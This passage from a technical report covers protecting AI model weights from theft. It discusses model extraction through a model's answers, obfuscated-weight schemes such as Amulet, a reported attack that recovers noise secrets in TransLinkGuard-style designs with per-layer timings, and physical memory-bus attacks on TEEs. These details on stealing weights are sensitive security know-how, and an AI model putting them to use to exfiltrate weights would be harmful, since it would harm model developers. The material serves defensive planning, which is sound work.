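A release policy that accepts only B200s in confidential mode, like the worked policy, excludes the unprotected links. With several H100s, the developer has to make sure the measured software never uses NVLink directly.

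### Copying the model through its answers

Any customer can try to learn about the weights from the model's answers, and no TEE can prevent this because the model has to answer. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovered a model's exact final layer through its public interface. The rest of the weights stayed secret, so the attack did not yield a usable model.

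An attacker can also train another model to imitate the original's answers. This gives the attacker some of the original's abilities but not its weights. Brown and colleagues say that such copies typically perform significantly worse than the original.

Providers can limit the number of queries or add noise to the answers. A query limit is harder to enforce when the customer also runs the servers. The measured software can count queries, but the count needs the same rollback protection as a sealed file.

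### Keeping obfuscated weights outside the TEE

Phones and laptops usually lack a confidential GPU, and their TEEs are too small for a large model. Some designs therefore store obfuscated weights in ordinary memory and run most of the arithmetic on an ordinary GPU. The TEE holds only the secrets needed to reverse the obfuscation.

In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) disguise each weight matrix W by multiplying it by secret random matrices:

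W′ = Q⁻¹ W S

The GPU computes with W′ and similarly disguised inputs. The matrices between neighbouring layers cancel out, so the TEE only has to disguise the user's input and restore the final result. Mao and colleagues tested 12 models, the largest being GPT-2-xl, on a laptop with Intel SGX. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything inside the TEE. The models' classifications didn't change.

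Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that the disguised weights reveal no information about the originals. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because if W contained only zeros, for example, so would W′. Trained weights don't look like that, so the leak may be negligible in practice, but the proof needs independent review. It also doesn't cover side channels or attacks through the model's answers.

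An older family of designs hides the data sent to the GPU by adding noise, which the TEE later subtracts. Generating completely new noise each time is slow, so some designs prepare a few noise patterns in advance and mix them in different proportions. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that this reuse lets an attacker separate the noise from the data and recover the secrets that protect the weights.

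They tested the attack on simulations of a design called TransLinkGuard, with ten noise patterns.

| Model | Time to recover one layer's secrets |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6.2 min |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.3 min |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 25.4 min |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 100.7 min |

At that rate, all 32 layers of the 8B model would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It also ran without a TEE, at 240 tokens per second instead of 18. Using more noise patterns slowed the attack but didn't stop it. Generating noise from scratch would prevent the attack, but it made inference 37 to 55 times slower than using precomputed noise.

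Saini and colleagues didn't attack Amulet, which uses new random masks for each request. That is encouraging, but Amulet is recent, and earlier designs also looked secure until someone analysed them closely. For the 1 TB model, running everything on confidential GPUs is the better choice.

### State attackers and cheaper thefts

Relying on key release is hardest to justify when the attacker has physical access to the server. Chuang and colleagues built their device from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They were studying what hobbyists could do, and a state has far more money and expertise. A state could also use forged attestation evidence to request the data key instead of attacking the running server.

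Customers can't expect a quick fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation, in line with the chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated a microcode update can't change the memory encryption.

Sakurai makes the strongest counterargument, that an attacker who can't reach the server can't install such a device. Keeping attackers away from the server doesn't rule out software attacks like Shen and Qin's on Milan chips. On newer hardware in a guarded building, attested key release still stops someone who copies a disk, steals a credential or has only remote administrator access to the host. Those attacks need no special equipment, and many more people could attempt them.

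For most developers, that is reason enough to use attested key release. It gives much less protection on a customer's own premises, where the host has the server for years and can open it at any time. A developer who expects a state to want the weights should keep them out of buildings that the state controls or can easily enter, even if every server there passes attestation.
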